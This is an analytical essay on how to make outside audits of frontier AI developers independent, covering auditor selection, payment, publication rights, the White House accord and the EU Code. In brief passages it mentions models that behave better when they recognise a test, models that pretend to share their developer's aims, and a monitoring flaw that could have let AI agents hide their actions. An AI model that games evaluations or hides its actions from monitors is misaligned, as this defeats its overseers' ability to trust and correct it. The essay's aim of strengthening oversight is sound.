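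In the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and still found the improvement, so the new system did more than attract more honest auditors.

The old system already had safeguards that people often propose for AI. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. These rules did not prevent widespread false reporting, which suggests that rotation and licensing are not enough while companies choose and pay their own auditors.

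Nobody knows how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory in the new system got all four. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 factories each. The bonuses started a year after the other changes. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that the bonuses improved reporting further, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

The changes also probably depend on each other. If nobody checks the readings, a factory can bribe an auditor who earns a flat fee. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency wins business, even with some back-checks. And auditors whose fee doesn't cover the cost of the tests may skip them, whoever appointed them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for any scheme that copies only one of the changes.

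The running example gives a rough idea of what such a reform could be worth. Suppose pressure from the developer leads the balanced auditor A to turn 25% of its rejections into passes. At a prior of 20%, A's decision value drops from 5.2 to 0.9. If a new way of appointing and paying A cut this share by 80%, to 5%, the value would recover to 4.34. The reform would be worthwhile if it added less than 3.44 to the cost of each audit.

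### A market with few developers and few auditors

Gujarat's experiment involved 473 factories and around 40 audit firms. By contrast, only six companies signed the White House accord on outside audits, and few organisations can audit them. An expert on biological weapons can't replace one who studies whether models deceive their developers, so a random draw to audit any one claim might have only two or three candidates.

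The value of a random draw also depends on who is in the pool. If the candidates are A, the strict auditor B and the lenient auditor C, a draw at a 20% prior is worth 3.6 on average to a decision-maker who knows which auditor it got. That is much better than letting a developer that only needs a certificate choose C, which is worth nothing, but worse than appointing B, which is worth 5.6. Excluding C would raise the draw's average value to 5.4, so most of the benefit comes from controlling who gets into the pool. Randomness helps most when nobody can tell which candidate is best, or when the developer might put pressure on whoever makes the choice.

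The accuracy bonus would be harder to copy. An engineering college could measure the same chimney as the auditor, with the same equipment, and treat its own reading as the truth. No comparable measurement exists for whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. A bonus for agreeing with a second auditor could reward both for making the same mistake. Basing the bonus on tests of models with planted flaws would be safer, because whoever pays it would know the right answer.

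Changing who pays the auditor can't solve every problem with the tests. Factories in both systems knew when their auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day. Similarly, an AI model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would mislead even an independently funded auditor.

Even honest audits need consequences to be effective. Gujarat's regulator often punished serious violations, sometimes by ordering a factory's electricity to be cut off. In a separate part of the experiment, which Duflo and colleagues describe in a policy report, retired officials roughly doubled government inspections from two to four a year, but pollution did not fall significantly. The inspectors found more violations, but there were still several steps between finding a violation and punishing it. An AI audit will probably also have little effect unless someone who can delay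 a release has committed to acting on it.

### Who could appoint and pay AI auditors

Proposals for AI differ mainly in how much they leave to the developer.

| Design | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays under strict terms | The developer | The developer | The developer, within limits set by the contract | The developer doesn't have to renew the contract |
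| Pooled fund or levy | The fund | All the developers together | The fund | Developers may influence a voluntary fund or leave it |
| Insurer | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer | The policy may not cover the worst losses |
| Licensed IVO | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The developer, while the government can withdraw the licence | The developer can pick the most lenient licensee |
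| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | The government | The institute depends on political support and, often, voluntary access |

Refusing a developer's money doesn't by itself make an auditor independent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that the company controls the terms whether it pays an evaluator or just invites one in, and that an unpaid evaluator can still face limits on what it reports.

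### Pooled funds and levies

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million in 2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, decide who qualifies as an assessor, and move assessors to a different company after a set period. They also want a protected way for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate.

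This proposal is the closest to Gujarat's new system, since no developer would choose its own auditor or set the fee. The fund could also pay for back-checks. But joining would be voluntary, and if six companies contributed equally, any of them could threaten to withdraw a sixth of the fund's income after a verdict it disliked. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, provide the initial funding, which could give developers influence over the fund from the start.

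Companies could also keep spending much more on auditors they choose themselves. For example, Anthropic's planned spending on its work with Accenture is at least $200 million a year, four times the largest annual contribution in the plan.

A compulsory levy would stop companies from withdrawing. The government could collect the money and leave appointments to an independent board, so that neither developers nor ministers decided who audited a particular model. The law would also have to require developers to give the appointed auditor access, because developers could otherwise regain control by restricting it. A single board could also repeat the same mistake at every company by always appointing auditors whose tests missed the same fault.

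### Insurers with their own money at stake

If the law required developers to insure against the harm their models cause, an insurer could hire an auditor to help decide whether to offer a policy and at what price. AI Frontiers favours this design because an auditor who approves a false claim may lose only some reputation, while an insurer who relies on that approval has to pay for the damage.

Insurers also have reason to prevent harm after they have sold a policy, because fewer accidents mean fewer claims. LawAI, a legal research institute, cites car insurers that offer safety training and monitor driving. A refusal to insure can stop a business altogether. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that nearly all major oil ports require tankers to have liability insurance. When tankers carrying Iranian oil couldn't get it, Iran's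 exports plummeted.

How strict an auditor the insurer wants depends on how much it could lose. Suppose it earns 10 by insuring a model whose safety claim is true and loses 100 if the claim is false. The decision-maker in the running example faces the same stakes, so at a 20% prior the insurer would also choose B. If the policy limited its loss to 50, it would do better with A, and if the limit were 10, it would do best with C. In both cases, people outside the contract would bear the rest of the harm.

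The worst AI accidents could cost more than any insurer owns. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the insurer, a larger one costs the insurer nothing extra, so it has little reason to pay for tests that distinguish the two. It may also exclude catastrophes from the policy.

Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure against AI disasters instead. A government can survive larger losses than an insurer can. Developers who use more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model would have to join the scheme and pay a risk-based fee for each training run. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, a measure of the computing power that went into the model. But if the fee depended only on computing power, a developer with excellent safeguards would pay as much as a careless one with an equally large model, and neither would save money by passing a strict audit.

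Insurers also set prices from records of past losses, and advanced AI has few. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, cited the difficulty of establishing liability for a "black box". If no insurer will cover a model, compulsory insurance amounts to a ban on that model. If the government lowers the required cover to avoid this, insurers have less to lose and less reason to hire a good auditor.

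Developers would probably choose their own insurers too. The insurer that most underestimated the risk would offer the lowest premium and win the business, and it might not discover its mistake for years. Insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms, such as leaks of customer data, than to safety claims about biological weapons.

### Licensed private auditors

Under the leading proposals for IVOs, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private auditors to certify developers that meet them. Supporters, including Gillian Hadfield, who developed the idea as "regulatory markets", argue that legislators understand AI systems less well than the companies do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say private auditors who compete for business could update their methods faster. Several American bills and a state law use versions of this design.

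*Liability for misuse of models* describes Dean Ball's proposal, in which certification would be optional but would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This gives developers a strong reason to take part, but it also makes a lenient certificate more valuable, because the certificate can protect them from lawsuits that might otherwise punish a false claim.

Since the developer still selects and pays the IVO, much depends on how the government treats the auditors it licenses. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways for a government to reward private regulators. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which companies and auditors gradually copy the most successful strategies. A bounty pays only when the regulator catches unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant incentive" pays every time unless the government finds that the regulator missed unsafe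 behaviour it should have caught.

Bounties can fail because developers adjust to their auditors. Suppose careful testing costs an auditor 2 more than careless testing, and the government offers a bounty of 10 for catching unsafe behavior. A developer with a careful auditor behaves safely, so there is nothing to catch. A developer with a careless auditor behaves unsafely, but the auditor doesn't notice. Neither auditor earns the bounty, and careless testing is cheaper, so auditors stop investing in better tests.

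With a vigilant payment of 10, the careful auditor keeps 8 after paying for the extra tests. The careless auditor keeps all 10 unless someone discovers what it missed, so careful testing pays better when the chance of discovery is above 20%. Back-checking one audit in five, as in Gujarat, would only just reach that level, even if the back-checks caught everything. A government that wants to use these incentives must therefore be able to check the auditors' work itself, or hire someone who can.

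### Government institutes

A government can also do the audit itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) drew on nine auditing systems from other industries to work out when governments should do this. The case for a public auditor is strongest when the risks are severe, the information is sensitive and the company's claims are expensive to verify.

For AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could review a company's management and security, and run tests that only involve questioning the model and reading its answers. By this reasoning, a government institute should help test the claim about biological weapons in the running example, because a mistake could be catastrophic and the results could help an attacker.

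Stein and colleagues think that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff for this work. Governments can share the work with companies. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced in February 2025 that the company would run tests it had developed with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Scale, which had an obvious interest in outside testing, argued that in-house government testing would be costly and slow. Under the agreement, developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute, so the government might never have seen the bad ones. A government that delegates testing should receive every result directly.

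Public auditors can be biased too. A government may want its own country's AI companies to succeed, and it can cut an institute's budget or replace its director after an unwelcome finding. A budget fixed for several years and a director whom ministers can't easily dismiss would give the institute some protection. The institute would still need a legal right to access, because a developer can turn it away if testing is voluntary.

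### Terms a developer can adopt now

A developer can give up some of its control over the audit without waiting for a new law or fund. It can fix the fee in advance, agree the scope with the auditor, guarantee access, let the auditor publish its findings and promise not to dismiss the auditor over them.

The fee should cover the full cost of the work, and the developer should owe it regardless of the verdict. If the developer gave the whole amount to a third party before testing began, and the third party released it on set dates, the developer could not withhold it later. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of its assessments and takes no money from others, but it never accepts funding that depends on the results.

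Control over publication has been more disputed. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*).

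Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what they conclude and publish, but it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. A right of approval is dangerous even if the developer rarely uses it, because the auditor knows while writing that the developer could block the report.

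Developers have secrets to protect, so the contract should specify what they can redact and how long they can take. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would allow redaction only within a time limit and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, doesn't let OpenAI redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

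Even redactions made for good reasons weaken an audit. After METR reported in November 2026 on how fast AI development was accelerating inside Anthropic, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that it had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he said the details could help other companies to speed up. The auditor should at least be free to tell readers whether the missing material matters. METR did so in its Frontier Risk Report, saying that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted.

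The contract should name the models, documents and employees the auditor can access, and for how many working days. If the developer provides any of these late, the deadline for the verdict and the release that depends on it should both move back by the same number of days. The contract should also cover the developer's next few models, so that the auditor doesn't lose access to them if it issues a rejection.

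Some measures to protect secrets could make an auditor more dependent on the developer. According to Reuters, the ideas under discussion include having company staff observe evaluators as they work, and preventing evaluators who are inside one company from working at another at the same time. Employees may say less to evaluators with a colleague watching. An auditor that can work with only one developer at a time has more to lose by upsetting it, so the restriction should apply to individual evaluators and not to the whole audit organisation.

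The developer and auditor can agree on scope more easily if they start from a safety claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific claims. The auditor can list the ways a claim could be false, propose tests for each, and state in the report which tests the developer refused. Readers need to know about large gaps in the testing, which can make even B's verdict worthless. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

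The developer should be able to end the audit only for reasons listed in the contract, such as a serious security breach. An outside arbitrator should decide whether a complaint justifies dismissal. If it doesn't, the auditor should keep its fee and its right to publish. The open letter also asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that continues after unflattering findings. Many of its signatories work for auditors and would benefit from these terms, but anyone who relies on the auditors' verdicts would benefit too.

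None of these terms requires the developer to hire the auditor again. Suppose an auditor on yearly contracts believes that a rejection would lower its chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. Each rejection then has an expected cost to the auditor of at least 40% of a year's fee. A nonrenewable three-year contract would remove that cost, although the auditor might still worry about its reputation with other developers, and the developer would have to train a new auditor every three years.

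### How the AEF-1 standard compares

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says METR staff contributed to it, and SecureBio also helped write it. SecureBio's summary of the standard covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, the auditor's control over its analysis, transparent methods and the protection of sensitive information.

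AEF-1 covers much the same subjects as the contract terms above, but it is mainly a way for an auditor to show readers how independent its work was. One of its conditions is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". When SecureBio considers its access insufficient, it says so in its public report. That warns readers, but a contract could have entitled SecureBio to more time.

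AEF-1's checklist also has gaps in its questions about personal ties. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that they cover whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. One person on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR disclosed the talks but could still answer "no" to the question about current employment. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months.

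Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 requires an auditor to disclose a competitor's shareholding but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the auditor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic still holds its stake or has any control over Goodfire. A rival's influence would be more likely to cause false alarms, the less harmful kind of error at a 20% prior. American heart specialists have a rule for similar conflicts in writing medical guidelines: panel members with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

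The open letter says that evaluators who work inside a company should have no other significant commercial business with it, which is stricter than requiring disclosure of business ties. As Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* suggests, Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture doesn't appear to meet that condition, because the two companies do other business together.

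A developer that wants to go further than AEF-1 could ask auditors about jobs, consulting and job offers over the past four years, and agree not to recruit the audit team until some time after the verdict. It could also guarantee access to later models in the contract, to address Bak-Coleman's objection that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage.

An auditor that hopes to work with the developer again is unlikely to sue to enforce the contract. The developer can make its promises more credible by publishing the terms and giving a regulator or an independent arbitrator the right to enforce them. It can also let the auditor take complaints directly to its board, as the open letter recommends.

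## What current laws and commitments require of an auditor

Few of the contract terms in the previous section appear in current rules for AI developers. The two main commitments to outside auditing, the White House accord of September 2026 and the European Union's Code of Practice, are voluntary. California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI, but neither law required an outside audit at signing.

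| Rule | Status | Does it call for an outside audit? | Who chooses the auditor | Who is qualified | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary, with six companies | Yes | The developer | Undefined | A committee of the company's board |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but helps to show compliance with the AI Act | Yes, with two exceptions | The developer | An evaluator with relevant expertise and good security who agrees to protect secrets | The EU's AI Office |
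| FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 | Yes, for the largest developers | The developer, from licensed IVOs | A licensed IVO | Federal overseers |
| Connecticut's pilot | Law passed in spring 2026 | No, certification is optional | The developer, from up to five approved IVOs | An IVO that the state approves | Courts, where a certificate helps the company |
| California's SB 813 | Failed in 2026 | No, certification would have been optional | The developer | A body accredited by the attorney general | Courts, where a certificate would have shielded the company |
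| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Signed in 2025 | No | The developer, if it wants an audit | Undefined | No audit report required |

The developer picks its own auditor in every row. The licensing schemes at least let a government decide which auditors are on the list.

### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It is about a page long, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of protection. The first is internal controls on its models, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. The second is an internal team that checks those controls, the third is an outside auditor, and the fourth is an independent committee of the board.

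Under the third layer, the company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This is narrower than assessing whether a safety claim is true. A filter can work as intended and still let a novice get help building a biological weapon, because its designers didn't anticipate some way of asking. An auditor who checks only how the safeguards operate would miss such gaps, which can make even the strict auditor B worthless. A developer should therefore ask its auditor to judge the design of the controls too.

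The accord's wording also lets a company choose between two kinds of auditor. It can hire accountants or security assessors, who routinely check whether a company runs its controls as described. Or it can hire someone able to attack a model, which is necessary for finding out whether those controls are good enough.

National Law Review lists other things the accord leaves open, including the auditor's qualifications, independence standards, testing methods and whether the public will see the results. No government agency approves the auditors or supervises the companies, and companies face no penalty for breaking the promise. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

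The board committee may be the most useful of the four layers. It receives the outside auditor's reports, which makes it harder for managers eager to release a model to hide bad news from the directors. The committee must also make sure the company fixes any problems, but the accord doesn't specify how it should respond to a serious problem or whether the company should delay a release. A committee could keep managers from overriding the auditor by deciding before the audit which findings will stop a release.

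The accord came without dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

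A company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. An auditor hired on 31 December would also start work up to a month before the company had to have the minimum standards in place, so the auditor might have nothing definite to judge the controls against.

The auditor could hardly report in time for the board meeting either. There are 19 US working days between the two deadlines, and an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more, according to a voluntary standard in the field. Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI will take four months. Directors who meet in January will probably have to rely on the company's own account, unless the company hired its auditor well before the deadline.

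The accord sets no minimum for an auditor's time or access, so six days on site would satisfy it. That is how long METR's team spent at OpenAI in total when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

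The accord's signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. That would be around the start of February, probably too early for the task force to learn much from audits under the accord.

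### Auditors named so far

Anthropic and OpenAI have both named outside assessors and linked them to the accord. On 15 October, Anthropic listed METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and said it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic has also written its own criteria for expertise and independence. Evaluators should know how to assess advanced models and how such tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally.

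Whether Accenture meets the last condition depends on what counts as dependence. Anthropic's spending on their joint work is a tiny share of Accenture's revenue, but it could be a large share of the income of the team doing it.

Anthropic's evaluators also have different rights to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, can publish without Anthropic's approval. If Anthropic removes customer data, legally privileged material or details of a model's architecture, METR can tell readers whether it thinks the removal was justified. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission, so Anthropic could allow a favourable report and block an unfavourable one. All three tiers would satisfy the accord, which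 doesn't require publication.

OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's statement that the four firms' assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this claim plausible. The accord does not mention the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised, so OpenAI can meet the commitments it made at the White House without providing that access.

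The four assessments cover only part of what the accord describes. They mostly test whether models misbehave on their own and whether OpenAI would notice. Checks on OpenAI's protections against biological and chemical misuse will have to come from other auditors, such as SecureBio. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, would come closer to the accord's question about controls, but in November METR and OpenAI had still not agreed on its scope.

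The terms vary even within one company's programme. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though it can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mother Jones sees these differences as a sign that OpenAI has too much control over the assessments. Some variation is reasonable, because a study of how OpenAI trains its models involves more secrets than a study of its published tests. But it means readers can't assume that two assessors working "inside OpenAI" were free to report the same things.

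OpenAI has also published protocols for its assessments that cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The accord requires none of these, so both companies have already gone further than they promised in some respects.

Among the other signatories, Google and Meta have already given METR access to internal models for its Frontier Risk Report, and AVERI audited Google DeepMind in 2026. (Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI, but the White House's December statement lists SpaceX.) If several of the companies choose METR, their results will be easier to compare, but the same blind spot could affect all of their audits. The accord does nothing to encourage them to use different auditors.

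### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires outside bodies to audit some high-risk uses of AI, but it doesn't generally require audits of companies that develop general-purpose models. *AI Audits*, a 2025 memo comparing audit rules, explains that the provisions for outside evaluation of these models are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Following the Code gives a developer more legal certainty that it is meeting its duties under the Act, but doesn't conclusively prove that it is. By September 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed the Code, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the provisions on outside evaluators.

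The Code is more specific than the accord about who can evaluate a model. Evaluators need expertise in the risk they are assessing, or experience testing models for it. They also need good information security and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. The developer must give them adequate access and resources without interfering in the evaluation.

These conditions are sensible, but none of them measures how often an evaluator is wrong. The lenient auditor C could have experienced staff, secure computers and a signed confidentiality agreement, and still miss 40% of false claims. A developer that follows the Code should also ask for the results of tests with planted flaws.

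A developer is exempt from outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already judged safe for the risk in question, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

The first exception saves money and loses fairly little if the two models really are alike. Suppose the balanced auditor A supported a claim about the earlier model, and the same claim about the new model is true exactly when the earlier one is. The probability that the new claim is false is then 2.7%. A fresh audit by an equally good auditor whose errors are independent of A's would be worth 1.46, compared with 5.2 for the original audit. But if the new model differs enough to bring the probability back up to 5%, skipping the audit loses 3.55 in value. A regulator should ask what has changed since the last model that an outsider tested, and how the developer knows that the changes don't matter.

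The second exception allows for the shortage of qualified evaluators, but a developer could use it after a half-hearted search. It might look too late, offer too little money or allow only a few days for the work, and then report that nobody suitable was available. Under the Code, the developer must treat the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In the running example, the right decision without an audit is to delay, so failing to find an auditor would not justify releasing the model.

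The developer records outside evaluations in a document called a Model Report, which it sends to the EU's AI Office. If there was no outside evaluation, the developer must explain why. The regulator therefore has a record that an audit is missing, which the accord doesn't provide. The developer still judges whether the risk is acceptable, so a bad result doesn't automatically stop a release, but the regulator can examine the developer's reasons.

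### American bills and state laws

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would go further than either voluntary scheme. According to AI Frontiers, this bipartisan bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk. The IVOs would report to federal overseers, so the government would receive an unfavourable report even if the company's directors preferred to ignore it. But developers would typically still select and pay the IVO. If the bill isn't law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

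Connecticut has already passed a similar law, though certification there is optional. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. A certificate would help a company defend itself in court but wouldn't protect it completely. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have offered more protection by shielding developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited organisation's standards.

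Connecticut's weaker protection is probably the safer choice while nobody knows how accurate the auditors are. If a company can still lose in court, the other side has a reason to ask how good the audit was, and a certificate from a lenient IVO may then be worth little. With only five places, the department will have to choose carefully, because one lenient IVO could attract many of the companies that want a certificate.

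*AI Audits* traces how California and New York both considered compulsory audits and then dropped them. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required an independent audit every year from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in September 2025. An earlier draft of New York's RAISE Act would have required yearly audits and a certificate signed by the lead auditor. Removing the audits made the bills easier to implement and reduced the risk to trade secrets, but meant that nobody outside a company had to confirm that it was following its own safety plan.

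California's governor signed SB 53 later that month. The law requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

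Both states therefore depend mainly on enforcement after something has gone wrong. ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Lawsuits can make developers more careful in future, and old audit reports may be useful evidence in them, but lawsuits come too late to inform the decision to release a model.

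Legislators in Illinois and Michigan proposed much more detailed duties in 2025. Under both bills, a large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary, and publish the full report within 90 days. The developer could redact the published version if it explained why, but the attorney general could see the original. Michigan's bill would also require the auditor to have people who understood corporate compliance and people who understood the safety of AI models.

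The auditors in those bills would mainly check whether a developer had followed its own safety plan. As with the accord, a weak plan could pass. But the auditors would also have to identify any part of the plan that was too vague to check, which would push developers towards testable safety claims.

The penalties, which included fines of up to $1 million, targeted developers that skipped or hid the audit rather than those that failed it. If one unit of loss in the running example is a million dollars, a needless delay costs $10 million, so a developer that feared a rejection might prefer to pay the fine. The attorney general could also seek a court order, which would be harder to treat as a business expense.

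### How much of the standard to define

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a security assessment firm that sells accredited AI audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and outside checks on the auditors' work.

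Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, asks for rules to protect careful auditors from competitors who do the work badly and undercut them (*I audit tech companies for a living*, Federal News Network, 2026). The history of credit rating agencies supports his concern.

Both firms could gain from the rules they want, especially if the rules favour the accreditations they already hold, so their proposed remedies call for caution. Their interest doesn't cast doubt on their description of the accord, because anyone can check that its text doesn't define independence. National Law Review makes the same criticism.

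Desai accepts that accreditation isn't enough. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance firms know how to examine a company's controls and evidence, but neither background is enough for the whole job. Desai cites, as progress, a new service backed by the American accountants' professional body that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Frequent testing makes sense because AI systems change so quickly, but a test designed for businesses that use AI agents may reveal little about whether a leading model could help someone make a biological weapon.

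There is also a reasonable case for leaving the standard flexible. National Law Review argues that detailed technical rules could soon be outdated, while a general duty to have effective controls and independent tests might last. A test that was hard for models in 2025 can be easy for models in 2026. Rules on qualifications could also exclude auditors who should qualify, such as strict auditors with low overall accuracy or specialists with only a few possible clients.

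These arguments apply much more strongly to testing methods than to independence. An auditor that owns shares in a developer faces the same temptation whichever of its models it tests, and a developer's power to block a report remains just as dangerous when the technology changes. Legislators could let auditors choose their methods while banning fees that depend on the verdict, requiring disclosure of other ties, and guaranteeing the right to publish a rejection.

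The accord's signatories could do much of this without a law. They have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. A shared definition of independence would be a good first one, because any company that hires an auditor by 31 December will have to define the term in its contract anyway.

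## Reading the audit report and checking the auditor afterwards

However carefully someone chose the auditor, the reader of its report still has to turn the verdict into a probability that the claim is false. Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in terms of odds:

Odds that the claim is false after the report = odds before it × (chance of this report if the claim is false ÷ chance of it if the claim is true)

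With a 20% prior probability that the claim is false, the odds that it is false are 1 to 4 before the report. The balanced auditor A is nine times as likely to support a true claim as a false one, so its support lowers those odds to 1 to 36, which is the same 2.7% probability calculated earlier.

The formula also works for reports that don't end in a pass or a fail. The reader has to judge how much more likely the auditor is to write this report if the claim is true than if it is false. In the running example, a release is justified only if the report is at least 2.5 times as likely when the claim is true. Support from the lenient auditor C is 2.475 times as likely, which falls just short, and a lukewarm report from a better auditor could fall short too.

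### What to check before relying on the verdict

The figure of 2.7% holds only if A tested the claim the reader is relying on. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion from a three-week test, in which the auditor found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A reader who takes this to mean that the model can't help hackers is relying on a much broader claim. The model might still help with familiar attacks, or sometimes help with novel ones, which could be enough for an attacker who keeps trying.

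An auditor's correct finding about one system may also not hold for the company as a whole. Developers run many versions of a model, including internal research models and versions for particular customers, and the public product may be the safest of them. Good filters on that product don't stop a thief from copying the model and running it without them. Desai warns that customers may mistake a narrow favourable finding for an endorsement of the whole system. If A's tests covered only 80% of the ways the claim could be false, the claim would still have a 6.7% probability of being false after A supported it. If they covered less than about 68%, A's support would not justify a release.

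The reader also needs to know what access the auditor had, but reports often leave this out. *Audit Cards* scored 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, on how much they disclosed. Thirteen gave no information about access or resources, and 17 gave none about how the evaluators were chosen or paid. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a disclosure standard for developers' own reports of chemical and biological tests.

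Auditors also have to take some things on the developer's word. In a three-week pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Anyone relying on those fixes is therefore trusting OpenAI's account of them.

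Finally, the reader should check which changes to the system would make the findings obsolete. *Audit Cards* recommends that auditors list these changes, such as substantial further training, new components or a new use. When METR (2026) reviewed a draft of an Anthropic risk report, it promised to publish an updated review if later changes to the report affected its opinions.

These problems can add up. The next table assumes that if the developer's statement is wrong, or the model has changed too much, A's verdict carries no information and the reader returns to the prior of 20%.

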